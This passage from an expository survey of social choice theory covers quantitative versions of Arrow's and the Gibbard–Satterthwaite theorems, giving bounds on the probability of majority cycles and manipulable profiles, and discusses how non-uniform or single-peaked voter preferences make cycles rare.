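where C is a positive constant that the proof does not specify. For three alternatives, the distance is ε rather than 9ε.

A rule produces a cycle with probability at least δ if it is more than k²ε away from every dictatorship and each alternative has at least a k²ε chance of beating each of the others. This bound does not shrink as the number of voters grows, unlike the probability of 1/(k!)ⁿ that Arrow's theorem guarantees.

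Conversely, a rule within distance d of one of the exceptions produces a cycle with probability at most d, because the exception itself never produces one. Cycles are therefore rare exactly when a rule is close to an exception, although the bounds for the two directions are very different.

Mossel notes a link to property testing, a branch of computer science that checks a large object by looking at a few random pieces of it. To test whether an IIA rule is close to one that never produces cycles, one can draw random profiles and check the results for cycles. A rule that nearly always passes must be close to one of the exceptions.

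### How the proof works

Kalai's calculation relies on balance, and several researchers, including Mossel, tried without success to extend it directly to all rules. Mossel's proof instead sorts rules by the influence of individual voters on each of the three decisions. Fix a small threshold η. Every rule for three alternatives fits at least one of these descriptions:

- Two different voters have an influence above η on two different pairs.
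- No voter has an influence above η on more than one pair.
- One voter may have an influence above η on several pairs, but nobody else does on any.

**Two influential voters.** Suppose voter 1 has influence on a versus b and voter 2 on b versus c. If the other voters' ballots let voter 1 tip the first decision and voter 2 the second, then some pair of rankings by these two voters produces a cycle, by the construction that proves Arrow's theorem. Two voters can rank three alternatives in 36 ways, so the chance of a cycle given those ballots is at least 1 in 36.

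It remains to show that the two opportunities arise together often enough. They would coincide with probability at least η² if they were independent, but each depends on the ballots of the other voters, whose answers to the two questions are negatively correlated, so in principle they might almost never coincide. Christer Borell's 1982 inequality rules this out. If two events each have a probability of at least η and depend on answers with a correlation of at most 1/3 in absolute value, they occur together with probability at least η³. The probability of a cycle is therefore at least η³/36. Two voters with an influence of 10 percent each are enough to guarantee a cycle in at least one profile in 36,000.

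This argument gives a weak bound for ordinary majority voting, because each voter's influence shrinks as the electorate grows. With a million voters, it guarantees a cycle in only about one profile in 70 billion, while the true figure is close to one in eleven. Rules that give each voter little influence need a different method.

Return to a rule that is the same for every pair, and suppose it treats the two alternatives in a pair alike. Reverse each voter's answer to "b over c?". The result matches her answer to "a over b?" with probability 2/3, so the two sets of answers resemble one set of ballots before and after a faulty machine has misread each vote with probability 1/3. Let q be the probability that the errors leave the group's decision unchanged. Kalai's formula then becomes

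P(cycle) = 1 − (3/2)q.

Mathematicians call a rule's resistance to errors of this kind its noise stability. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012), a set of lecture notes, states Kalai's result in these terms. A dictatorship has the highest possible q, 2/3, because only an error on the dictator's own ballot matters. Majority rule with many voters has a q of 60.8 percent.

Mossel, Ryan O'Donnell and Krzysztof Oleszkiewicz proved in *Noise stability of functions with low influences* that no balanced rule in which every voter has very little influence has a noticeably higher q than majority voting. This theorem, known as "majority is stablest", raises Kalai's lower bound for rules that treat voters alike in large groups from 8.08 percent to 8.77 percent, the figure for majority voting. Majority voting is therefore very nearly the best way to avoid cycles without giving some voters more power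 than others.

Committees illustrate the theorem. Dividing nine voters into three committees of three raises the probability of a cycle from about 8 percent, under a single majority vote, to 10.1 percent. With three such groups of nine and a majority vote among the groups, it rises to 13.7 percent. Each additional layer amplifies the effect of errors, and the probability tends to 25 percent. Keller's earlier paper *On the probability of a rational outcome for generalized social welfare functions* proves Kalai's conjecture that no monotone, balanced rule can exceed this.

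The proof of "majority is stablest" replaces the voters' answers with random numbers from a bell curve. If no voter has much influence, this substitution hardly changes the probabilities, for much the same reason that the margin in a large election follows a bell curve. Once the votes are continuous, the question becomes geometric. Another theorem of Borell's shows that the most stable rules are thresholds, which choose an alternative when its support exceeds a fixed quota.

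Mossel uses a stronger version that also covers unbalanced rules. Replacing the rule with thresholds that favour the same alternatives equally often makes each average in Kalai's formula almost as low as it can be, so it is enough to examine thresholds. Mossel proves that thresholds produce a cycle with at least a fixed probability, of the order of ε²⁰, unless one alternative almost always comes first or one almost always comes last.

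If only voter 1 has much influence, fixing her ranking leaves an election among the other voters. There are six such elections, one for each ranking she could have, and the other voters have little influence in all of them. If any of the six has a noticeable probability of a cycle, the whole rule produces a cycle with at least a sixth of that probability.

Otherwise, in each of the six cases, one alternative is nearly always first or nearly always last. Two of the three decisions are then almost constant once voter 1's ranking is known. Replacing them with exactly constant decisions rarely changes the outcome and yields a rule that never produces a cycle. The original rule is therefore close to one of the exceptions, such as a dictatorship of voter 1.

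Mossel extends the result from three alternatives to k by applying it to each trio. The rule decides a pair the same way in every trio that contains it, so if the rule is close to a dictatorship on one trio, it is close to a dictatorship by the same voter on any trio that shares a pair with it. The theorem has a factor of k² because the small changes needed for each pair add up, and Mossel expects that a better proof would remove it.

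### Keller's bound

The cycle probability guaranteed by Mossel's theorem shrinks extremely fast as ε gets smaller. The proof replaces votes with bell-curve variables, which is accurate only if every voter's influence is tiny. The influence threshold η must therefore be tiny too, and a rule with two voters just above η is guaranteed a cycle probability of only η³/36. Mossel expected the true bound to be a fixed power of ε.

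Keller proved this within a year or so. In Keller's version, the probability of a cycle is at least a constant times (ε/k²)³ for any IIA rule at distance ε from the exceptions. Keller gives a direct argument for rules in which at least one decision is almost constant. Kalai's formula then expresses the probability of a cycle as two positive terms minus a third, and Keller bounds the first two from below with Borell's inequality and the third from above with a companion inequality. For rules that aren't close to any of the exceptions, Keller uses Mossel's theorem.

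One of Keller's examples shows that the third power is close to the best possible. Suppose that a always beats c, and that a beats b and b beats c unless the vote on that pair is very lopsided the other way. If the two quotas are set so that each upset has probability ε, the rule is at distance ε from one that always puts a first, and a cycle occurs only if both upsets happen at once.

If the upsets were independent, both would happen with probability ε². But they require many voters to prefer b to a and many to prefer c to b, and only one of the six rankings (cba) contains both preferences, compared with one in four if the preferences were independent. This mild negative correlation has a much larger effect in the tails of the bell curve, so the joint probability falls to roughly ε³, apart from a logarithmic factor. When ε is 1 percent, both upsets happen in a few elections per million.

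In this example the group ignores its voters when choosing between a and c. Keller also measures rules by how far each pairwise decision is from being constant or controlled by one voter. If every decision is at least ε away, the lower bound is a constant times a much lower power of ε. The exponent approaches 9/8 as ε approaches 0 and is about 1.43 when ε is 1 percent. This bound is also tight up to logarithmic factors.

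The same method gives a better lower bound on a rule's cycle probability. Arrow's theorem implies only that the probability is at least one in 6ⁿ, or about 0.167ⁿ. If no pairwise decision is constant or controlled by one voter, the probability is at least a constant times approximately 0.458ⁿ. This is close to the 0.471ⁿ for the rule that almost always puts one alternative first, and Keller conjectures that no rule satisfying Arrow's conditions has a lower cycle probability.

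### What the constants are worth

These theorems matter because they hold for any number of voters, but most of their numerical guarantees are too small to be useful. Suppose C in Mossel's theorem is 1. For a rule with three alternatives that is 10 percent away from every exception, δ is then exp(−10²¹), a decimal with more than 400 billion billion zeros before its first nonzero digit. Arrow's guarantee of one in 6ⁿ is better unless there are more than 500 billion billion voters.

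For three alternatives, Keller's proof gives a cubic bound of ε³/50,000, but only for rules within 2 to the power −500,003 of an exception. For all other rules, the guarantee is a fixed constant taken from Mossel's theorem at that distance. This constant is so small that the number of zeros after its decimal point is itself a number with about three million digits. Keller describes the constant as "extremely low" and lists a more direct proof as one of the main open problems.

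A simpler result of Mossel's has reasonable constants but depends on the number of voters, n. Its proof uses only the argument about two influential voters and the fact that a decision is nearly constant if all influences are below a small multiple of 1/n. If a rule with three alternatives is more than about 3 percent away from every exception, its cycle probability is at least 1/(1.2 billion × n³). This bound is stronger than 1/6ⁿ from 17 voters onwards, but with a hundred voters it is still less than one in a quadrillion.

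The evidence that failure is common in the everyday sense comes from the rules that Kalai's formula handles directly. When the electorate is large, a balanced rule that treats all voters alike and all pairs of alternatives alike produces a cycle in at least roughly one random profile in twelve. For the many rules between these and a dictatorship, the theorems guarantee that the probability of a cycle does not vanish as voters are added, but finding that probability requires a calculation for each rule. The calculation is often easy, and in the nine-voter example Kalai's formula needs only a few lines of arithmetic.

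### What the theorems assume

The formula requires voters to rank independently of one another, but the rankings need not be equally likely. Mossel's proof also works if every ranking is possible and as likely as its reverse, though the bound weakens quickly as some rankings become rare. The exponent of 1/ε is 3 + 1/(2α²), where α is the probability of the rarest ranking. For three alternatives under impartial culture, α is 1/6 and the exponent is 21. If the rarest ranking has a probability of 5 percent, the exponent is 203. Keller's bound does not carry over directly to these non-uniform distributions.

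As Koehler and Mossel recount, later work extended the theorem to independent voters who draw from any distribution that gives every ranking a positive probability. This only partly answers the objection that real preferences aren't uniform. If 60 percent of a population prefers a to b, most voters in a large electorate will almost always do so too, and the majority decision on that pair is nearly constant. When all pairs are like this and the population's majorities form a ranking, majority voting returns the same ranking almost every time, which makes it close to one of the theorem's exceptions. The theorem then allows cycles to be arbitrarily rare. Voters who influence one another aren't independent, so they need separate treatment.

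IIA is the other essential assumption, because without it the rule would not split into three separate decisions. The Borda count violates IIA and never produces a cycle, because it ranks alternatives by their total scores. Keller poses the open problem of proving a version of the theorem without IIA that relates the probability of a cycle to how far a rule is from satisfying IIA. Until someone proves one, the quantitative versions of Arrow's theorem apply only to groups that decide every pair separately.

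## The view that failure is common: the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem with probabilities

Suppose all voters draw their rankings at random, and then one of them, also picked at random, swaps her ballot for another random ranking. Friedgut and colleagues proved that with three alternatives, the probability that she prefers the new winner to the old one cannot be exponentially small in the number of voters, unless the rule is close to one of the exceptions to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Two later papers extended the result to any number of alternatives. All three papers give explicit lower bounds, but these are far below the frequencies found by studying an actual rule such as plurality.

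### Two ways of counting

The share of manipulable profiles measures how often at least one voter could gain by misreporting. The random swap is a stricter test, because a voter who knows nothing about the other ballots must find a beneficial misreport by chance.

In the earlier example of plurality with three voters and three alternatives, 36 of the 216 profiles, or one in six, are manipulable. At each of these profiles, one or two voters can gain, and each of them can do so with two of the six possible ballots. Manipulation therefore succeeds in only 96 of the 216 × 3 × 6 = 3,888 combinations of profile, voter and new ballot, or about one in 40.

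Friedgut and colleagues define voter i's manipulation power as the probability that a random new ballot helps her. Let S be the sum of these powers over all n voters. A random voter who tries a random new ballot then succeeds with probability S/n. In the example, S is 0.074. An attempt can succeed only at a manipulable profile, so at least a fraction S/n of profiles are manipulable.

Any lower bound on S must depend on the rule's distance from the exceptions, because a rule that follows voter 1 on all but a few profiles gives voters few opportunities to gain. In the first two papers, the exceptions are rules that depend on only one voter's ballot and rules under which at most two alternatives can ever win. As before, ε is the rule's distance from the nearest exception. With three alternatives, the distance from the nearest rule of the second kind is the probability of the least likely winner.

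### Three alternatives

For three alternatives, Friedgut and colleagues prove that S is at least Cε⁶. If the rule is neutral, meaning that it treats all alternatives alike, S is at least C′ε². C and C′ are constants that don't depend on n, so a random voter's attempt succeeds with probability at least Cε⁶/n.

The division by n is unavoidable. Suppose a thousand people vote, but the rule applies plurality to the first three ballots and ignores the rest. This rule is far from every exception and S is still 0.074, yet a random voter's attempt succeeds only 0.0074 percent of the time, because 997 of the voters have no power.

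The proof turns a choice rule that is hard to manipulate into a ranking rule that satisfies IIA and rarely produces a cycle. The quantitative version of Arrow's theorem then limits how rare those cycles can be.

**From few manipulations to near-independence.** Suppose each voter's ranking of a and b is fixed. Each voter can still place c above both, between them or below both, so 3ⁿ profiles are possible. Let T be the probability that a wins in a randomly drawn profile and b wins after the position of c is redrawn on every ballot. If T is small, the position of c has little effect on the choice between a and b.

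Friedgut and colleagues show that T is at most 6S. Suppose a voter lowers c on her ballot without changing the order of a and b, and the winner changes from a to some other alternative. If she already preferred that alternative to a, she gains from the change. If she preferred a, she still does afterwards, because only c has moved, and it moved down, so she would gain by changing her ballot back. Every such change of winner therefore gives her a manipulation in one direction or the other.

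These changes must be common if T is large. Among the 3ⁿ profiles, let A be the set where a wins and B the set where b wins. If lowering c hardly ever led out of A or out of B, both sets would be almost closed under lowering c. T. E. Harris proved in 1960 that two sets closed under lowering c overlap at least as much as independent sets of the same sizes would. But A and B cannot overlap, since each profile has one winner. So when both sets are sizeable, many ways of lowering c must lead out of A or B.

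**From a choice rule to a ranking rule.** Define a ranking rule G that compares a and b using only the voters' rankings of that pair. G counts how often the original rule elects each of the two over all possible positions of c, and ranks higher the one elected more often. G satisfies IIA by construction.

If a wins at some profile, and G also prefers a to b and a to c, then G has a winner there and no cycle. A cycle can occur only where G disagrees with the actual winner about some pair. Suppose that, for given answers on a and b, these alternatives win with probabilities p and r as the position of c varies, and r is the smaller. The redraw then turns a win for a into a win for b with probability pr, which is at least r². Averaged over all answers, the probability of a disagreement about this pair is therefore at most √T. There are three pairs, so

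P(cycle under G) ≤ 3√(6S).

**Applying the quantitative Arrow theorem.** G is nearly as far from the exceptions to Arrow's theorem as the original choice rule is from the exceptions to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. By Keller's bound, the probability of a cycle under G is at least a constant times ε³. The square root in the inequality doubles the exponent, so S is at least a constant times ε⁶. If the choice rule is neutral, so is G, and Kalai's stronger result shows that the probability of a cycle is at least a constant times ε, so S is at least a constant times ε².

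The constant C is of the order of the square of Keller's constant, which is already too small to be of practical use. Friedgut and colleagues also derive an alternative bound from Mossel's simpler bound for Arrow's theorem, under which S is at least about 10⁻⁸ε⁶/n⁶. Working through their inequalities gives a constant nearer 10⁻¹¹. Even with 10⁻⁸, the bound guarantees only that S is at least about 10⁻³² for a thousand voters and a distance of 0.1.

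The inequality is much more useful for a neutral rule that also treats all voters alike. If the number of voters is odd, G can also treat all voters and all pairs alike, and by Kalai's formula it then produces a cycle in at least 8 percent of profiles when the electorate is large. Setting 3√(6S) to 0.08 makes S about 0.00012. With 1,001 voters, every rule of this kind is therefore manipulable in at least about one profile in 8 million. This bound is still small, but it involves no unknown constants.

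### Four or more alternatives

Friedgut and colleagues could construct G for any number of alternatives, but they could not show that few manipulations imply near-independence when there are more than three. Their paper describes two partial extensions. Lirong Xia and Vincent Conitzer adapted the proof to any fixed number of alternatives, for rules that satisfy five conditions. Plurality, the Borda count and several other well-known rules satisfy them, and under each a random attempt succeeds with probability at least proportional to 1/n. Shahar Dobzinski and Ariel Procaccia treated two voters and any number of alternatives. They assumed that an alternative never wins if both voters prefer the same other alternative, and obtained a bound of ε/k⁸.

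Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, gave up the link to Arrow's theorem. They prove that under a neutral rule for four or more alternatives, at distance at least ε from every rule that depends on one ballot, the share of manipulable profiles is at least

ε² / (10⁴ n³ k³⁰).

Their idea is to look for places where three different winners meet. Picture every profile as a point, join two points if the profiles differ in one voter's ballot, and colour each point by its winner. A manipulation always crosses a border between two colours, but not every border crossing is a manipulation. Majority voting between two alternatives, for example, has a long border and no manipulations. Where three colours meet, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem guarantees a manipulation.

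A neutral rule cannot elect the same alternative every time, so some voters must be able to change the winner. If only one voter could do so often, the rule would be close to one that depends on her ballot alone, so there must be at least two such voters. Neutrality makes all pairs of alternatives interchangeable. We can therefore assume that redrawing voter 1's ballot changes the winner from a to b with probability at least ε/(nk³), and that redrawing voter 2's ballot changes it from c to d with at least the same probability. This step needs at least four alternatives because a, b, c and d must be distinct.

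Suppose two profiles differ only in voter 1's ballot, with one electing a and the other b, and two others differ only in voter 2's ballot, with one electing c and the other d. Changing one voter's ballot at a time, in both profiles at once, can transform the first pair into the second. Each change preserves that voter's order of a and b during the first half of the route, and her order of c and d during the second half.

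The winners are a and b at the start and c and d at the end, so they must change somewhere. Suppose a change to voter 7's ballot during the first half makes b win instead of a. Voter 7 ranks a and b in the same order on both ballots. If she prefers b, she gains by making the change, and if she prefers a, she gains by undoing it, so one of the two profiles is manipulable. The same argument applies to a switch between c and d in the second half.

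Otherwise some step of the route brings in a third winner. The four profiles on either side of that step differ only in the ballots of two voters, and at least three alternatives win among them. With everyone else's ballot fixed, the election becomes a choice rule for two voters with three or more possible winners, and neither voter controls it alone. By the original theorem, some profile of this two-voter election is manipulable, and so is the corresponding profile of the full election.

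**Counting the routes.** Every pair of border crossings has its own route, and every route leads to a manipulable profile. Isaksson and colleagues show that at most 2n(k!)ⁿ⁺⁴ routes can lead to the same one. Dividing the number of routes by this limit gives a lower bound on the number of manipulable profiles. As a share of all profiles, it is

ε² / (2n³ k⁶ (k!)²).

Two of the three factors of n come from the borders, because each voter's influence may be as small as order 1/n. The third comes from the length of the routes.

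The factor (k!)² grows very quickly with the number of alternatives. To replace it with a power of k, Isaksson and colleagues repeat the argument with smaller steps, each of which swaps two neighbouring alternatives on one ballot. This gives the bound with k³⁰. The bound with (k!)² is stronger for fewer than 20 alternatives, but the smaller steps give simpler manipulations, each of which rearranges at most four neighbouring alternatives on a ballot. A random voter who shuffles a random block of four neighbours therefore gains with probability at least ε²/(10⁹n⁴k³⁴). With ten alternatives there are 3.6 million possible ballots, but a voter can try every such shuffle in fewer than 170 attempts. This matters for proposals to protect elections by making manipulations hard to compute.

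### Rules that favour an alternative

Neutrality conflicts with treating all voters alike. Take Condorcet's profile abc, bca, cab. Renaming a as b, b as c and c as a gives the same three ballots in a different order. A rule that ignores who cast which ballot must then pick the same winner, but a neutral rule must pick a different one, so no rule can do both. Most rules in common use treat voters alike and break ties by some fixed order of the alternatives, so they are not neutral.

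Mossel and Rácz add the practical example of a search engine that merges several lists of results and may have to exclude pages in the wrong language, whatever the lists contain. Some elections also include candidates who cannot win. In 2010 a dead man was on the ballot for the New York State Senate and received 828 votes.

Without neutrality, the two long borders may share an alternative. For example, voter 1 may often be able to switch the winner between a and b, and voter 2 between a and c, while d never wins. Mossel and Rácz look for profiles where both voters have this power at once, because three winners meet there. They first group the profiles by which voters prefer a to b, a method they take from Friedgut and colleagues.

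In some groups, voter 1 can switch the winner from a to b at almost every profile, so whether she can do so depends almost entirely on the answers to one question. If the same is true of voter 2 and the answers to "a over c?", Borell's inequality ensures that both voters have this power at the same profile often enough, as in the proof of the quantitative Arrow theorem.

In other groups, voter 1 can switch the winner at some profiles but not at others. Such a group contains many places where she gains or loses this power without anyone's order of a and b changing. Near each of these places there is either a manipulable profile or a set of ballots by the other voters that makes voter 1 a dictator over three or more alternatives. If such sets are common, Mossel and Rácz examine the boundary where her dictatorship ends. This boundary is large because the rule as a whole is not close to depending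 on one voter, and it also has manipulable profiles nearby.

For a small number of alternatives, this argument gives a bound of ε⁵/(4n⁷k¹²(k!)⁴), where ε is still the distance from rules that depend on one ballot or have at most two possible winners. Some of those rules are very easy to manipulate, such as one that always elects voter 1's last choice, but the bound does not apply to them or to rules very close to them.

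Mossel and Rácz therefore prove a separate theorem for a single voter. If a rule for one voter is at distance ε from always electing her favourite among some fixed set, then at least ε³/(10⁵k¹⁶) of her possible rankings are manipulable. Together with a similar argument for rules with two winners, this lets them measure ε from the rules that nobody can ever manipulate. For any number of voters and three or more alternatives, the share of manipulable profiles is then at least

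ε¹⁵ / (10³⁹ n⁶⁷ k¹⁶⁶).

These exponents are large mainly because the last step replaces ε with ε³/(10⁶n¹²k²⁴) and then raises the result to the fifth power, which accounts for 60 of the 67 factors of n. Mossel and Rácz write that they did not try to optimise the numbers and do not believe their methods can produce the best possible ones.

*Between Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite; A representation theoretic approach* (Falik and Friedgut, 2012) covers outcomes between a single winner and a complete ranking. It relaxes a form of IIA, whereas most results of this type allow occasional cycles.

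### How often plurality is manipulable

One can calculate the frequency directly for a particular rule. An example is plurality under impartial culture with four alternatives, many voters and alphabetical tie-breaking, in the case where a and b are ahead of c and d.

If a and b are tied, a wins, and any supporter of c or d who prefers b to a can elect b by voting for it. If b is one vote ahead, any supporter of c or d who prefers a to b can vote for a and create a tie, which a wins. At any other margin, manipulation is impossible because one ballot cannot bring about a result that its owner prefers.

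Each voter adds 1 to the margin of a over b with probability 1/4, subtracts 1 with probability 1/4 and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The variance of the margin is n/2, and by the bell curve each value near zero has a probability of about 1/√(πn). The two leaders must also be ahead of c and d. When a and b are level, their leads over c and over d have a correlation of 1/3, so both leads are positive with probability 1/4 + (1/2π) arcsin(1/3), or 0.304. There are six possible pairs of leaders, and the probability that somebody can gain is

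6 × 2 × 0.304/√(πn) ≈ 2.06/√n.

This is 6.5 percent for a thousand voters and 0.2 percent for a million. The same calculation for three alternatives gives 1.47/√n.

When a profile is manipulable, about a quarter of the voters could each gain by changing only their own ballot, and a random ballot gives such a voter a gain a quarter of the time. With a thousand voters, a randomly chosen voter who tries a random ballot gains about 0.4 percent of the time. Averaged over all profiles, about 16 of the thousand voters can gain, and this number grows with √n. Mossel and Rácz leave open whether it must grow at least that fast under every rule that treats voters alike.

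### What "non-negligible" means

The next table compares the theorems with plurality for a thousand voters, four alternatives and a distance of 0.1.

| Source of the figure | Share of manipulable profiles |
|---|---|
| Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem (at least one profile) | 10⁻¹³⁸⁰ |
| Mossel and Rácz, any rule | at least 10⁻³⁵⁵ |
| Mossel and Rácz, cruder bound | at least 4 × 10⁻⁴⁰ |
| Isaksson and colleagues, neutral rules | at least 10⁻³³ |
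| Isaksson and colleagues, cruder bound | at least 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Plurality, calculated directly | 6.5% |

Plurality is much further than 0.1 from any exception, and its distance from the nearest rule that depends on one ballot is almost three quarters. Using that distance instead of 0.1 would raise the bounds for neutral rules by a factor of only about 50, which explains little of the gap.

Friedgut and colleagues describe the probability of a successful manipulation as "non-negligible". In this literature, the term is borrowed from computer science and means that the probability shrinks no faster than one over some fixed power of the size of the problem, so 1/n⁶⁷ qualifies but 1/2ⁿ does not. The distinction matters for large enough electorates, because any exponential eventually overtakes any power. With four alternatives and a distance of 0.1, the bound for general rules is better than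 the one-profile guarantee from about 226 voters. But for an electorate of any ordinary size, a probability of 10⁻³⁵⁵ is effectively zero.

The true minimum is unknown, but for a thousand voters, four alternatives and neutral rules at distance 0.1, it lies between 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ and roughly 6.5 percent. (Plurality is neutral if ties go to the alternative with the earliest supporter on the list of voters, and this barely changes its figure.) Plurality also shows that any general bound must fall with the number of voters, at least as fast as 1/√n. It is uncertain whether the bound should rise or fall with the number of alternatives, k. Isaksson and colleagues suspect that their factor of k³⁰ is an artefact of the proof, and say that for neutral rules the correct bound may increase with k, as the frequency for plurality does between three and four alternatives.

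### A measure without probabilities

Every figure above depends on the impartial culture model, which Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026) call "far from realistic" in *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?* They measure the strength of a manipulation without a probability model, as the number of extra copies of her sincere ballot a voter would need to do as well as she can by lying.

Suppose 101 people vote by plurality, with 50 for a, 50 for b and one for c, and ties go to a. The last voter ranks c first, b second and a last. She can elect her second choice by voting for b. If she votes sincerely, a wins unless at least 50 more voters with her ranking join her. Her lie is worth 50 votes, and in general a lie under plurality can be worth about half the electorate. Under instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places, a lie can be worth n − 1 votes. Under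 the Borda count it is never worth more than k − 2 votes, however many people vote.

Berker and colleagues prove that no rule can improve on the Borda count in this respect if it treats all voters alike and allows every alternative to win. For any such rule, if a fixed number of extra sincere ballots always makes up for the best lie, whatever the size of the electorate, that number is at least k − 2. Their proof, like that of Isaksson and colleagues, uses the boundaries between sets of profiles that elect different alternatives. Berker and colleagues use points that have profiles electing each of the k alternatives arbitrarily close to them. The measure describes the worst case, so a rule can score badly even if the profiles that produce the bad score almost never occur.

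## The view that failure is rare: real preferences are not uniform

Nearly every probability so far rests on impartial culture, under which the population is evenly split on every pair of alternatives and chance alone decides each majority. People who think failure is rare reply that populations are seldom evenly split, and that a large electorate will have the same majorities as the population it is drawn from. The economist Gordon Tullock made an early version of this argument in *The General Irrelevance of the General Impossibility Theorem* (1967). He placed voters on a map of possible policies, as Duncan Black had done in 1948 with a straight line.

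### Voters on a line

Suppose the alternatives are a low, a medium and a high tax rate, labelled a, b and c. Voters who like the low or the high rate best will usually put the medium rate second. Such preferences are single-peaked, which Grofman's *Some notes on voting schemes and the will of the majority* defines to mean that the alternatives can be ordered so that every voter's preferences, drawn as a graph, change direction at most once, from up to down.

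With three alternatives, this means nobody ranks b last, which leaves the rankings abc, bac, bca and cba. Consider the cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. Only abc puts a above b, so if a beats b, more than half of the voters have the ranking abc. They all prefer a to c, so c cannot beat a. The opposite cycle is impossible for the same reason, because only cba puts c above b.

The argument applies to any three options in a longer list, so majority voting with an odd number of voters always produces a complete ranking. The median voter's favourite comes first. If a rival lies to the right of it, the median voter and everyone to her left vote against the rival, and together they are a majority.

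Barbaro and Kurella (2025) note in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* that single-peakedness is sufficient but not necessary to rule out cycles. Large electorates rarely satisfy it exactly, since a single voter who ranks the medium tax rate last violates it. In *Partial single-peakedness*, Feld and Grofman (1986) draw attention to a neglected 1969 paper by Richard Niemi on electorates that satisfy it only in part. In Niemi's simulations, which started from impartial culture, a consistent majority ranking became more likely as the share of voters with single-peaked rankings grew.

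Even a small share of voters with single-peaked preferences can make cycles rare. Suppose one voter in ten picks a ranking at random from the four single-peaked ones, while the other nine pick from all six. On average, the nine split evenly on every pair. Three of the four single-peaked rankings put b above a, and three put b above c, so 52.5 percent of all voters prefer b to a, and the same share prefer b to c. A cycle requires b to lose one of these two votes, which is very unlikely in a large electorate.

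### Voters on a map

Tullock's map has two dimensions, such as spending on schools and spending on the army. Each voter has a favourite point and prefers whichever proposal is nearer to it, so the line midway between two proposals separates their supporters. If voters are evenly spread around a centre, any line through the centre cuts the electorate in half, and any other line leaves a majority on the side that contains the centre. The proposal nearer the centre therefore wins. Proposals can be ranked by their distance from the centre, so there are no cycles.

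Because a finite electorate is never perfectly even, the lines that cut it in half miss the centre by a small distance. This distance is at most r, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of voters. A proposal can beat one nearer the centre only if it is farther out by no more than 2r, so three proposals can form a cycle only if they are almost equally far from the centre. If the positions of a million voters follow a bell curve, 2r is typically less than one percent of their standard deviation, and a cycle among proposals so similar in appeal matters little.

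### A five percent tilt

The same comparison between a systematic preference and random variation can be made without a map. Suppose each of n voters has the ranking abc with probability 0.05 and otherwise draws one of the six rankings at random. Each voter then prefers a to c with probability 0.05 + 0.95/2, or 52.5 percent. The expected margin of a over c is 0.05n votes, with a standard deviation very close to √n.

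| Voters | Expected margin for a over c | Standard deviation | Chance that c beats a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 5 | 10 | 31% |
| 1,001 | 50 | 32 | 5.7% |
| 10,001 | 500 | 100 | 3 in 10 million |

Nearly all cycles in this electorate require c to beat a. With 1,001 voters, a cycle occurs about 3.7 percent of the time, compared with 8.8 percent under impartial culture. With 10,001 voters, cycles almost never occur, although 95 percent of voters still rank at random.

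The expected margin grows in proportion to n and the random variation only in proportion to √n, so any fixed tilt outweighs the random variation when n is large enough. A one percent tilt needs 25 times as many voters as a five percent tilt to have the same effect. In a committee of eleven, even a five percent tilt makes almost no difference.

### Which way the tilt points

A tilt away from uniform preferences can also create cycles. *Some Remarks on the Probability of Cycles* (List 2001) uses a test by the political scientist Nicholas Miller, which cancels abc ballots one for one against cba ballots, bca against acb, and cab against bac. A majority cycle exists exactly when the surplus rankings are abc, bca and cab, or all three of their reverses, and each surplus is less than half of the three combined.

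List applies the test to the probabilities in the population. As the electorate grows, the chance of a cycle tends to zero if they clearly fail the test and to one if they clearly pass it. In the example above, the only surplus is abc, so the chance tends to zero. If the five percent were split equally among abc, bca and cab, an electorate of a million would almost certainly have a cycle. List calls impartial culture "a rather unstable limiting case" because arbitrarily small departures from it can lead to either result.

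List considers the first result more plausible, partly because its conditions are easier to meet. If the six probabilities depart from one sixth by small random amounts, the population's majority preferences are cyclic 8.8 percent of the time and form a ranking the rest of the time, since such departures have the same statistical pattern as the random variation in a large sample under impartial culture. Anyone arguing that cycles are rarer than this therefore has to explain why real departures from uniformity favour a ranking.

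One reason real preferences are not uniform is that voters share a dimension such as left and right. Another is that they may be trying to judge the same thing. Condorcet's jury theorem holds that if each voter is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. List and Robert Goodin extended the theorem from two options to several. If one option is correct and each voter is slightly more likely to vote for it than for any other, the correct option becomes more likely to be the Condorcet winner as the number of voters grows.

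### The worst case for large electorates

Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman (2003), in *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*, proved the 8.8 percent ceiling on cycle probability for three alternatives, which applies when the population's own majorities are consistent. They showed that the probability of a cycle stays above zero in very large electorates only if the population is tied on all three pairs, and that impartial culture produces the most cycles among populations with these ties. The result also holds if voters may rank alternatives as equal.

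The result is a reason not to read too much into more lifelike models. Bradford Jones and colleagues had simulated 1,000,001 voters who could be indifferent between alternatives. They found cycles in 5.6 percent of cases instead of 8.8 percent, and attributed the drop to the added realism. But by the theorem of Tsetlin and colleagues, any change, realistic or not, that leaves the population's majorities consistent must lower the figure or leave it unchanged.

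"Consistent" also excludes some populations that have no outright cycle. Suppose a quarter of the population has each of the rankings abc, acb, bac and cba. Then a ties with b, b ties with c, and 75 percent prefer a to c. In a large electorate drawn from this population, a almost always beats c, while b beats a half the time and c beats b half the time, independently. Both happen together a quarter of the time, which produces a cycle. Such populations matter little in practice because they require two exact ties.

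The restriction to large electorates is more important. Tsetlin and colleagues describe a population in which slightly more than half of the voters have the ranking abc and the rest are equally divided between bca and cab. If 50.2 percent hold abc, a majority of the population prefers a to b, b to c and, barely, a to c. In an electorate of 1,001 voters drawn from this population, c beats a 45 percent of the time, which almost always creates a cycle. With a million voters, the probability that c beats a is about 3 in 100,000. For more than three alternatives, Tsetlin and colleagues only conjecture that impartial culture is the worst case.

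The psychologist Michel Regenwetter and his co-authors studied these questions in a programme called behavioural social choice, which treats ballots as a sample from a population. In *On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule*, Regenwetter, Adams and Grofman ask how often a voting procedure applied to a sample gives the same result as the majority preferences of the population. In *A general concept of majority rule*, Regenwetter, Marley and Grofman (2002) define majorities for almost any kind of preference data, not just complete rankings. Their definition covers numerical utilities and probability distributions over preferences.

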